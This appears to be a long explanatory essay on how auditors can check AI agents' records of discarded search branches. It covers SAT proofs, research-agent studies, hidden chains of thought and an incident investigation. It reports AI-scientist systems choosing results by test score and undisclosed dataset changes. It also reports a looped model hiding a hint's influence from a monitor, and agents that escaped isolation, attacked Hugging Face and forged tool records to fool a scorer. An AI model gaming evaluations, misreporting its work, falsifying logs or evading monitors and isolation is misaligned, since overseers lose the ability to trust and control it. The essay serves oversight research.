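Heule and colleagues applied this method to a much larger search. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest. They investigated whether the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. They proved that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

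Each number becomes a variable that is true if the number goes in the first group and false if it goes in the second. The triple 3, 4, 5 becomes two clauses, one requiring the first group to contain at least one of the three numbers and the other requiring the same of the second group.

For 7,824, the certificate is a list of which number goes where, and a program can check it in a second. No such list exists for 7,825, so the researchers split the problem into a million cases and had a solver rule out every one. This took about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 cores. The resulting DRAT proof was almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes compressed.

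With 7,824 as the limit, exactly one of the million cases had a solution, and anyone who has that solution can ignore the other 999,999 cases. All million matter when the limit is 7,825, because a solver that wrongly ruled out even one case might have missed the only way to divide the numbers.

Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate instead of the full proof. It records how they split the problem into cases, but not the reasons for closing each case. A solver can use the splits to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours, and checking the proof takes about 16,000 more. The researchers judged this a smaller burden than downloading and unpacking many terabytes.

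Ruling out a million cases does not prove the result if the list omits a case. The validation therefore includes a separate proof that the cases cover every possibility. It also covers the researchers' shortcut of placing 2,520 in one of the two groups from the start. Because the groups are interchangeable, this removed half of all possible divisions without a search. The program that turned the problem into clauses has only 19 lines, so a person can check it by hand.

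*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) repeated the exercise with a different solver and a formally verified checker. Confirming that the million cases covered the whole search took 12 minutes, while confirming that each case was closed took 2,608 processor days. Checking a record for missing branches can therefore take far less computation than checking the branches themselves. The proof still depends on the clauses being a correct translation of the problem.

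A certificate of this kind is a poor explanation. Heule and colleagues describe such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. They also found a short reason why no valid division can include 7,825. In every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824, 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't join either group. A reader can check both triples with a calculator. But the claim about every valid division rests on a search that ruled out all the alternatives, so even the short explanation depends on discarded branches.

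### Why an agent's reasons for pruning are not a proof

When an agent prunes a branch, it may leave a sentence such as "60, 4 and 5 can't make 24". The sentence is true, but a checker needs more than that. Two numbers can be combined in six ways (one sum, one product, two differences and two quotients). Three numbers contain three pairs, and each pair's six results can be combined with the remaining number in six ways, which makes 3 × 6 × 6 = 108 calculations. A list of all 108, none of which equals 24, would be a certificate for that branch.

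Many recorded reasons for dropping a branch, such as a note that it "looks unpromising" or a search score of 0.2, justify spending time elsewhere but don't rule the branch out. Suppose an agent has found a delivery route for £400 and drops another branch. A log entry showing that tolls alone on that branch come to £450 would prove that it contains no cheaper route, whereas a low score would leave that possibility open.

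A bigger difficulty is that the record doesn't cover every possible branch. In the Game of 24, four numbers allow 36 opening moves, with six possible results for each of six pairs. A model proposes some of these moves and the controller keeps a few. Even if the record proved that every branch in it fails, a move the model never proposed could still lead to a solution. Tree of Thoughts left 26 of 100 puzzles unsolved, and its logs are no evidence that those puzzles lack a solution.

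For open-ended work, nobody can list all the branches in advance. An agent investigating a server failure may test 12 possible causes and rule out 11, but no record of those tests can show that there isn't a thirteenth. The agent should claim only what the log can support, which is that it tested these 12 causes and the evidence fitted only one.

When a task has precise rules, as with timetables or circuit designs, an agent can get a certificate by translating the rules into a formula and running a solver with proof logging. The auditor then has to check the translation and the proof, but can ignore the agent's own reasons for dropping branches. LogicTrack similarly passes single reasoning steps to a solver.

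### Counting the attempts behind a success

A claim that a method works usually rests on a test that can succeed by luck. Suppose each useless method has a 5% chance of passing. If an agent tries 20 useless methods and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64%, compared with 46% for the 12 edits in the earlier autoresearch example. At 100 attempts it is over 99%, and some research agents try several hundred.

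A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of attempts. With 20 attempts, each method must pass a test that a useless one passes only 0.25% of the time, which keeps the overall chance of a false success just under 5%. The auditor has to know the number of attempts to apply the correction. If the log lists only five of the 20, the auditor will set the limit at 1%, and the true chance of a false success will be about 18%.

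The count alone can also overstate the risk of a false success. If the 20 attempts are three methods in different wordings, and the versions of each method pass or fail together, the risk is about 14%. The Bonferroni correction still limits the risk in that case, but it may reject a method that works.

Testing the winning method once on new data avoids the need to rely on the record. A useless method has a 5% chance of passing that test, however many attempts came before it. Such a test is easy to run for a small language model but very expensive for a drug, so the record of failed attempts matters most where a new test is hard to arrange.

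### How two AI scientist systems chose their results

Luo and colleagues tested whether automated research systems select results unfairly. They studied two systems that can carry a project from idea to finished paper. Agent Laboratory gives each candidate experiment a score between 0 and 1 and picks the highest-scoring one. The AI Scientist v2 explores a tree of experiments and has a model compare all the candidates at once.

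Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit a model to the training data, use the validation data to choose between versions, and save the test data for one final measurement. If a system uses test scores to choose between versions, the winner's reported score will tend to be too high, because it includes the luck that helped that version win.

To rule out memorised answers, the researchers invented a task in which a program must work out a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes. From each of 20 projects they took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then inverted the test scores, so that the test ranking was the reverse of the training and validation rankings. Each system made ten choices per project with the original scores and ten with the inverted ones, for a total of 200 in each condition.

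| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, inverted | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the bottom candidate in the first condition but chose it almost half the time in the second. Agent Laboratory changed less, but it chose the top candidate 35 percentage points less often. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same candidates in both conditions. In the second condition, the bottom candidate had the worst training and validation results but the best test score, which should have made a careful researcher suspect an error.

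The experiment shows that test scores influence the choice, but it doesn't show how much this inflates published results. In an ordinary project the three measures often agree, and the same candidate would win with or without the test scores. An auditor who has only the winner can't tell whether test scores changed the choice, because the winner could have a good test score in either case. The losing candidates' training, validation and test scores would show whether the system had passed over a candidate that did better on validation.

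The same study found other choices that the finished papers left out. In one experiment, the researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test examples wrong labels, so a legitimate method could score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or more in four of 20 runs. It had used a subset of the data or made up a new dataset, and its papers sometimes did not disclose this. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper mentioned it. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had trained on the test data.

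The systems also made arbitrary choices about how to measure success. In 82% of the runs where Agent Laboratory chose from a list of 20 datasets, it took the first four. The AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its datasets from the easiest group when the prompt included the best previous scores, and 18% when it didn't. In all 20 runs that listed two equally valid measures of accuracy in one order, Agent Laboratory reported only the first. When the order was reversed, it usually reported both. The researchers found no evidence that it was picking the more flattering measure.

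### What the logs and code added for an auditor

Luo and colleagues then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the auditor. For each of four problems, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the problem. The model judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, the logs and the code.

| Problem | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | False-positive rate, with logs and code |
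|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

The auditor did about as well as random guessing when it had only the paper. With the logs and code, it found 67% of the cases of selection by test score, up from 32%, and its false-positive rate for that problem barely changed.

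A false-positive rate of 30% is high for practical use. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submitted projects have a given problem. At the overall rates, the auditor would catch 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the other 900, so only about 22% of its warnings would be correct. A journal could use it to help choose which projects a person should examine, but not to decide whether to reject one.

Some of the improvement may come from how the researchers built the cases. Neither system had trained on test data, for example, so they inserted that fault into existing projects by hand and altered the logs to show it. A real system might train on test data without logging it, which would leave the auditor with less evidence to find.

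The auditor also received the logs and the code together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The researchers didn't compare a log of the winning experiment alone with a log of all the experiments. The discarded experiments probably matter most for detecting selection by test score, because that fault consists of leaving them out. The winning experiment's code may be enough to detect training on test data. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require complete logs and code with every AI-generated paper. That seems reasonable, but their experiment doesn't establish the smallest record that would be enough.

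### The Navier–Stokes proof and the dispute over credit

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations can be verified without a record of the discarded branches. It shows that a fluid starting smoothly from rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. One example is enough to settle whether this can happen. The proof checker Lean has confirmed every step, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, identifies this translation between human and computer language as the difficulty with formal proofs.

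How the agents found the proof is a separate and bitterly disputed question. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), they had a result for the Euler equations, a version without viscosity, by 15 August. They used a strategy called smooth forcing, which Buckmaster said almost nobody else was pursuing. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours it later linked to Buckmaster and Alpöge.

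Buckmaster had also put drafts of the work into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He asked the company whether its model had trained on those sessions and said he got no answer. He has called for an independent investigation, but says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the data and is not accusing anyone.

OpenAI denies using the pair's work, writing in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of it before publication. The company recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with an outside force, and points out that its agents solved a version without one. It also says it offered to show the pair all the prompts it had used. According to Axios, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different". Buckmaster disputes this. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl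 of controversy*, reports that the full Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's.

A similar method is weak evidence of copying, because both teams could have got it from published work. Quanta Magazine reports that both relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, called them the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says that OpenAI's paper cites their research. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The official problem also includes versions with an outside force, and OpenAI assigned those versions to some of its groups.

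The record of the search could help separate these explanations. When a group of nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem, OpenAI's staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later, the staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received such help, so some of its ideas may have come from groups that failed.

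An investigator would therefore want the messages from both the unsuccessful groups and the successful one, the staff's prompts, the pages the agents opened and the time of each event. If the key idea developed gradually through failed attempts, or appeared after an agent opened one of Córdoba's papers, that would support OpenAI's account. If it appeared fully formed in a prompt from staff, the investigator would have to find out where the staff got it.

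Even a complete record of the search might not settle the matter, because a model can also absorb ideas in training. OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August and switched the agents to a newer version during the search. The company first wrote that it could not rule out anonymised data from the pair's use of its products having helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. A day later, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the company called it "impossible" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months had influenced the system. That statement doesn't cover earlier prompts. The Next Web points out that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's assurances. They would need records of what went into the training data and when.

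The agents' logs are unlikely to resolve two other points in the dispute, which concern what people did. Altman attributed the effort to rumours on the internet, but the mathematical physicist Peter Woit could find none from as early as 1 September. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck pushed to remove Alpöge as an author, and Bubeck has called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

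The failed attempts also matter to claims about how capable the system is. OpenAI tried it on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens in total, less than half of them on Navier–Stokes. The proof establishes that the system can solve one such problem. Company representatives said a similar effort would cost a customer $15 million. Someone deciding whether to spend that on another problem would want to know how many problems the system tried and failed to solve, and how far it got on them.

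Several mathematicians now want AI companies to disclose more than the proof. In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) argues that anyone who uses agents to prove a result should explain in detail how they did it, including the training data, the prompts and the dates. The Leiden Declaration asks authors to disclose their tools and computing resources, and to say when they can't trace where an idea came from. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), written by an advisory group that consulted the mathematical community and received over 600 replies, asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. According to Woit, it also calls for details of how results were achieved.

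Some readers of Woit's post objected that nobody asks human mathematicians to document their inspiration, and that a computer-checked proof is already easier to verify than most human work. They are right about verification, but Woit's proposal is mainly about credit and learning how to use the new tools. Another reader, the mathematician Peter Shor, described how someone mentioned a problem and an approach to a researcher at another university, who soon published a similar result. The first person could do little to correct the record because the exchange was a conversation. The 2.7 million messages between OpenAI's agents could provide much better evidence if the company has kept them and lets an independent investigator read them.

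## Search that leaves no full written record

OpenAI could hand over the messages between its agents, since they exist as text. The reasoning behind a single answer from a commercial model is harder to obtain, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the full chain of thought from ordinary customers, and some of a model's search may never become text.

### What a customer receives

OpenAI's guide for developers explains that a program calling one of its reasoning models gets a summary of the reasoning only if the developer asks for one. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar arrangement for Claude, in which a different model writes the summary and no setting returns the raw text. Google also offers only summaries for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, according to its *Gemini thinking*.

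| Provider | Returned by default | Available on request | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The answer | A summary | Included when OpenAI does not store the conversation |
| Anthropic, current models | The answer and a reasoning block with no readable text | A summary | In every reasoning block |
| Google, Gemini 3 | The answer | A summary, which may be empty | In every reasoning step |

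The encrypted block lets a model continue its earlier reasoning. The developer's program sends the block back with the next request, and the provider's server decrypts it. The customer can store the block but can't read it. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, the blogger Patrick McCanna describes opening the logs that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his computer. He expected to find reasoning but found a 600-character signature and no text.

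This restriction is fairly recent. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries and encrypted the rest. Outsiders could therefore study Claude 3.7's reasoning directly but can't do so with current Claude models.

Even the summaries need careful labelling in a log. Some Claude models write short progress notes for the person watching the agent, and when a developer turns summaries on, these notes look the same as summaries of reasoning. Google Cloud's *Thinking* calls the text in Agent Studio the "full thinking process" in one place and a summary in another. Summaries can also be missing from the output. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply on the company's behalf confirmed that its older o3 models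 sometimes left them out, particularly when the request included tools, which agents nearly always use.

An auditor also needs to know which earlier reasoning the model could draw on at each step. OpenAI's service drops saved reasoning when a customer switches to another family of models and, from GPT-6.2 onwards, when someone has edited the conversation that preceded that reasoning. A field in the response gives the reason for each removal. If the developer logs this field, an auditor can tell that the model continued without its earlier reasoning, even though nobody outside OpenAI can read the removed reasoning.

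### Parallel attempts behind one answer

Some commercial products also run a search that the customer cannot inspect. In 2025 Google introduced Gemini Deep Think, which generates several solutions in parallel and revises or combines them, according to InfoQ (2025). The Decoder reports that Google compares this to a person approaching a hard problem from several directions at once. Neither description gives the number of attempts or the rule for choosing among them.

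OpenAI offers a "pro" mode for difficult tasks. Its guide says this mode does more work than the standard one and combines it into a final answer, and that OpenAI charges for all the tokens. The guide doesn't specify whether the extra work consists of parallel attempts, how many there are, or how the system picks or merges them. Google's guide to thinking doesn't cover parallel attempts, and Anthropic's describes a single process in which Claude tries approaches, checks the results and abandons the approaches that fail.

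If a customer's bill shows that a question used 10,000 reasoning tokens in standard mode and 80,000 in pro mode, the customer can infer that the model did about eight times as much work in pro mode. But the bill would be the same whether the model made eight separate attempts, one attempt eight times as long, or four attempts and a lengthy comparison.

This matters most for claims about fair selection. If a researcher runs an analysis once in pro mode and reports the result, the researcher's log correctly shows one request. But the service may have tried several analyses during that request and returned the one that looked most convincing. An auditor wouldn't know how many attempts to correct for. The developer can at least record that the request used pro mode, so that nobody mistakes one request for one attempt.

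### Why providers withhold the reasoning

Providers' main commercial reason for withholding reasoning is to prevent distillation, or training a smaller model on a larger one's output. OpenAI describes its rules for removing saved reasoning as one of its safeguards against distillation. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* that the US government and American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of distilling leading models, including by copying their reasoning steps. Anthropic's stated reason is "preventing misuse", which could cover distillation and much else. Leaving out the summary also lets the answer start to appear sooner.

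OpenAI also gave a safety reason when it released its first reasoning model in 2024. It wanted to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable, and it did not want to show users such unfiltered text. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning supports the first point.

These are good reasons not to publish every chain of thought, but weaker reasons to refuse an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, who would read a limited number of chains and could not use them to train a rival model. McCanna reports that customers can get Claude's full reasoning under an enterprise agreement, which suggests that controlled access is practical.

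Customers also object that they pay for text they can't check. Anthropic charges for all the reasoning tokens, including those it leaves out of the summary. A developer can't easily get around this by telling the agent to write its reasoning into its answer, because several current Claude models may refuse.

As a compromise, a customer could save the encrypted blocks, which contain a copy of the reasoning that only the provider can read. After an incident, an investigator could ask the provider to decrypt the blocks for that run. This would work only if the provider agreed and still had the keys, but a customer who discards the blocks loses the option.

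### Rebuilding a search from a summary

In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild search trees from models' reasoning on life-and-death problems from the board game Go. They used full reasoning chains where they could get them and summaries where they could not. In a life-and-death problem, the player must find the move that saves or captures a group of stones, even against the opponent's best reply. A model therefore has to compare several first moves, and the researchers know which one is correct.

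A language model converts the reasoning into a tree. Each move the reasoning model considered becomes a node, with its replies below it and a judgement of win, loss or undetermined at the end. The order of the nodes shows when the model switched from one first move to another, and a return to an earlier one counts as backtracking. On 300 sampled problems, two human experts using a Go program agreed with the extracted trees 93% to 98% of the time.

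The table shows results for the easiest of three levels in the main test, when the models had to find a move without a list of options.

| Model | Text available | Correct first moves | Tokens of text | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | Full chain | 27.8% | 31,100 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Full chain | 17.0% | 14,600 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Summary | 65.0% | 700 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summary | 23.0% | 1,700 | 16.0 |

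A 700-token summary is thus enough to recover a small tree. Bai and colleagues found that summaries still show which moves the model proposed, how it judged some of the resulting positions and where it switched branches. If a summary records that the model considered and rejected a move, an auditor has some reason to believe that it did.

But the auditor can't tell why Gemini 3.1 Pro's tree has fewer than half as many nodes as Kimi's. Gemini, the better player, may have needed to examine fewer moves, or its summary may have left some out. The high agreement with experts doesn't settle this, because they compared each tree with the text they had, and a tree can match a summary perfectly but still lack most of the branches in the original reasoning.

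Bai and colleagues accept that measures of length are not comparable between summaries and full chains. Missing branches could also distort their main measure, a score for search efficiency:

100 × (0.5 × (1 − W) + 0.3 × F + 0.2 × (1 − R))

W measures effort wasted on wrong first moves, F measures whether the model found the correct move at once, and R reflects how late that move came among the candidates. Suppose a full chain has 20 nodes, 12 of them under wrong moves. If W is the share of nodes under wrong moves, it is 0.6, and the first term contributes 20 points. A summary that leaves out eight of those 12 nodes lowers W to a third and raises the term to 33 points, which makes the same search look more efficient.

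Researchers could measure this loss with an open model. They would extract a tree from its full chain, have a second model summarise the chain, extract another tree from the summary and count the missing branches. Until someone does this for the summarisers that providers use, an auditor should treat a summary as a partial list of what the model tried. The summary can't show that the model considered no other options, or that it reported the only analysis it ran. Go is a favourable case, since a move has an exact name such as P15 and survives summarising better than a vague idea would.

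### Several paths in one internal state

A summary condenses existing text, but some models do part of their reasoning in a form that was never text. An ordinary language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and produces one token, which is added to the input for the next. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the written chain of reasoning to a scratchpad. A model can do only so much in one pass through its layers, so it writes down an intermediate result and continues from there.

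Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets a model reason without writing out its steps. The model feeds its last internal state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, which would commit it to one option. The internal state can be a mixture of several options.

Suppose a model must decide whether a route leads from S to G. S leads to A and B, A is a dead end, and B leads to G. A model that reasons in text has to name A or B first, and if it names A, the log will contain a false start and some backtracking. A model that reasons in continuous states can produce a blend of S, A and B in the first step and add G to it in the second. It finds the route without trying A separately or deciding to drop it, so there is no discarded branch to log.

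In 2025 Zhu and colleagues proved that a transformer with two layers can search in this way. In their construction, the state after c steps is an evenly weighted blend of every point the model can reach within c steps. If every reachable point is at most D steps away, D continuous steps are enough. In the best known result for comparable models that reason in text, the models needed on the order of n² steps for a network of n points.

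The theory shows that such a search is possible, and the Coconut experiments used GPT-2, a very small model by current standards. Neither establishes that commercial models search this way. Hao and colleagues could still recover something like a record by stopping the model partway through, having it continue in words, and using its word probabilities to estimate how much weight each candidate had at that point. An auditor would need access to the model to do the same.

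### Monitoring looped models

A looped model, like the small one that Cui and Ye studied, reuses the same layers several times before it produces each token. If it has some layers that run once and others that repeat, its effective depth is

layers that run once + number of loops × layers that repeat

ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B, for example, runs all 48 of its layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. Unlike Coconut, it still writes an ordinary chain of thought. The worry is that the model needs to write down less of its reasoning when it does more computation per token.

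*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested this by running the same models with four, six and eight loops. In five of the eight tasks, the prompt presented the correct answer as a user's guess. A second language model, the monitor, read the chain of thought and flagged it if it showed that the guess had helped produce the answer. In stress tests, the prompt also told the model to hide the guess's influence.

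Their score adjusts for questions the model could have answered anyway. If a model is right 40% of the time without the guess and 80% with it, the guess must account for at least half of its correct answers. A monitor that flags a quarter of those correct answers gets a score of 0.25 / 0.5, or 50%. The table gives scores for the smaller Ouro model (1.4 billion parameters) when it was prompted to conceal the guess.

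| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The model solved about as many problems at both depths on most tasks, so a loss of ability doesn't explain the drop. The length of the text doesn't appear to explain it fully either. In some of the deeper runs, the model presented the guess as an independent check on its answer or left it out. On the other five tasks, scores from the chain of thought stayed roughly level.

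Wang and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped models were generally harder to monitor. That comparison is noisy because the models also differed in their training. The experiment that varied the number of loops is cleaner, but it covers one family of small models, and the clearest drops in monitorability came when the prompt told the model to conceal something. Its results are a reason to record how many loops a model used, if the provider discloses it, and to be more careful with chains of thought from runs with more loops.

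### What is confirmed about GPT-6 Astra

These questions became prominent in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth, another name for looping. Kahn treats the report as fact and writes that, according to OpenAI researchers, the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. About a week later, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka wrote that OpenAI had not officially confirmed the report, though he thought it highly likely to be true. In October, Wang and colleagues still called it speculation.

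OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka points out that a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4 would also fit this description. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses from Pachocki's statement that Astra has three or four loops. Huginn, an academic model, has run with as many as 64 loops.

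Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI found Astra's chain of thought substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. This doesn't show that looping is the cause, because more capable models make fewer mistakes and so have less to correct in writing. Raschka argues that reusing layers does not by itself suppress visible reasoning. It may move more of the work into internal states, but so may making an ordinary model larger. The Ouro models, which are looped, write chains of thought that a monitor can read, so Kahn's article goes too far in describing the final answer as a looped model's only output in natural language.

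Several safety researchers worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry standard. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network gave an example of what could be lost. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

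Kahn also describes Prefix Sliding, which keeps the original prompt and the last few thousand tokens of reasoning but discards much of what came between. Here the reasoning does exist as text for a time, so an engineer could save it as the model writes it. An auditor would then need to know when each passage left the model's context, because later steps could no longer draw on it directly.

### Evidence from internal activity

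Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, can sometimes reveal options that the model never wrote down. In 2025 Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. The model ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that representation, it used "habit" instead.

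"Habit" was in effect a discarded branch, and even a complete log of the text would have missed it. The evidence is stronger than a written explanation would be, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the output change. But they had to examine a single short passage closely. Doing this for every step of a long agent run would be far more work, and the internal activity takes up far more storage than the text.

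Newer tools translate an agent's internal activity into readable text, which makes it easier to search. But a translation can be wrong or incomplete, so an auditor should treat it only as a lead. If it suggests that an agent considered hiding a failed test, the auditor can look for matching actions in the log, or ask the provider to suppress that internal signal and see whether the agent behaves differently. A translation that shows nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence, since the tool may have missed something.

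## Whether the record is complete, true and readable

A lead from a model's internal activity is only as useful as the log an auditor checks it against. The attack on Hugging Face was a hard test of OpenAI's logs. In July and August 2026, three outside researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, using its records to work out what the agents had done. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

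### The material and how OpenAI selected it

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but they found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined the attack, mainly hoping to learn how the test's scorer worked.

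The researchers had a copy of the board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and full chain of thought. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

The agents' chains of thought included options they never acted on. A scan of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating, but none of them did. A list of actions would not have shown that they considered it, so anyone studying the agents' inclinations needs a record of the options they discarded.

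OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much this set covered, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for their authors. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could find authors for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

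It then supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, some of which were already in the first set. These were all the ExploitGym runs by the two models involved, from 7 to 13 July, whose text contained the board's location. An outsider can work out what this rule would miss much more easily than what a search for "signs of intrusion" would miss. For example, the rule would miss an agent that joined the attack without touching this board. The larger set also changed the findings, because METR learned only at this stage that some of the transcripts contained false tool records.

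### What the transcripts left out

METR repeated its check on the larger set. An AI agent searched the transcripts for the action behind each of 100 random messages and found it for 93. It traced six more to an agent in the set but not to a specific action. In several of these cases, the transcript broke off early or a system reset had erased the relevant part. It could not identify the author of the remaining message. METR concludes that its transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity and record a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

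This check works because the board and the transcripts came from different systems, so a gap in the transcripts leaves a message on the board unexplained. The check is not very precise, since with 93 successes in 100, the true share could plausibly be from about 86% to 97%. It also can't detect agents that never posted on the board or that communicated elsewhere. METR found that some agents did use other channels, including outside services, but its scans suggest that these carried only a small minority of the messages.

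Agents may also have altered the board itself. METR thinks they probably didn't but can't rule it out. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to a system that hosted it, and METR had no transcripts from the week before the copy.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not recover them all in the time available, so the researchers estimated them. They looked for moments when an agent saw the time, such as in the output of a command, and spaced the messages between those moments evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 and, ten messages later, 10:20, they would place the fifth message at 10:10.

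To test the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is a weaker check on estimates in long stretches without any. Errors of this size hardly affect an hourly chart of activity, but they could change the outcome of a dispute about which of two agents had an idea first, as in the argument over credit for the Navier–Stokes proof.

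### False entries, and two accounts of them

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained false tool records, entries that did not match what had run. The agents were trying to mislead an automated scorer they expected to read their transcripts, although OpenAI was not using one. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test.

The true number is probably higher, because the scan missed at least one agent that METR knew had done this. Subtler falsification would also be harder to find. METR argues that if agents had attempted it on a large scale, some moderately severe cases should have turned up. That argument is reasonable if agents developed the technique through visible trial and error, but it would not apply to an agent that succeeded without leaving failed attempts behind.

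OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, stating that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR partly agrees, since it found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier entries in the transcripts. Some agents edited log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which a different mechanism produced.

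The accounts conflict over entries that were already false when the system wrote them. METR states that agents altered outputs in the transcripts it received, and gives an example in which the recorded result does not match the recorded command. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different log, but neither report says so. Without that explanation, METR's evidence is stronger because METR cites particular entries.

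### How linked hashes expose a change

An append-only log accepts new entries but is not supposed to allow changes to old ones. Linked hashes let an auditor check whether old entries were changed. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash.

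Suppose an agent tests two edits and reports the worse one. Each log entry includes the previous entry's hash, and the program calculates the entry's own hash from everything in it, including that earlier hash. The four-character hashes here are made up, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit A scored 0.62 | none | 7c1e |
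| 2 | Edit B scored 0.81 | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | Agent reported edit A | a94b | 30d5 |

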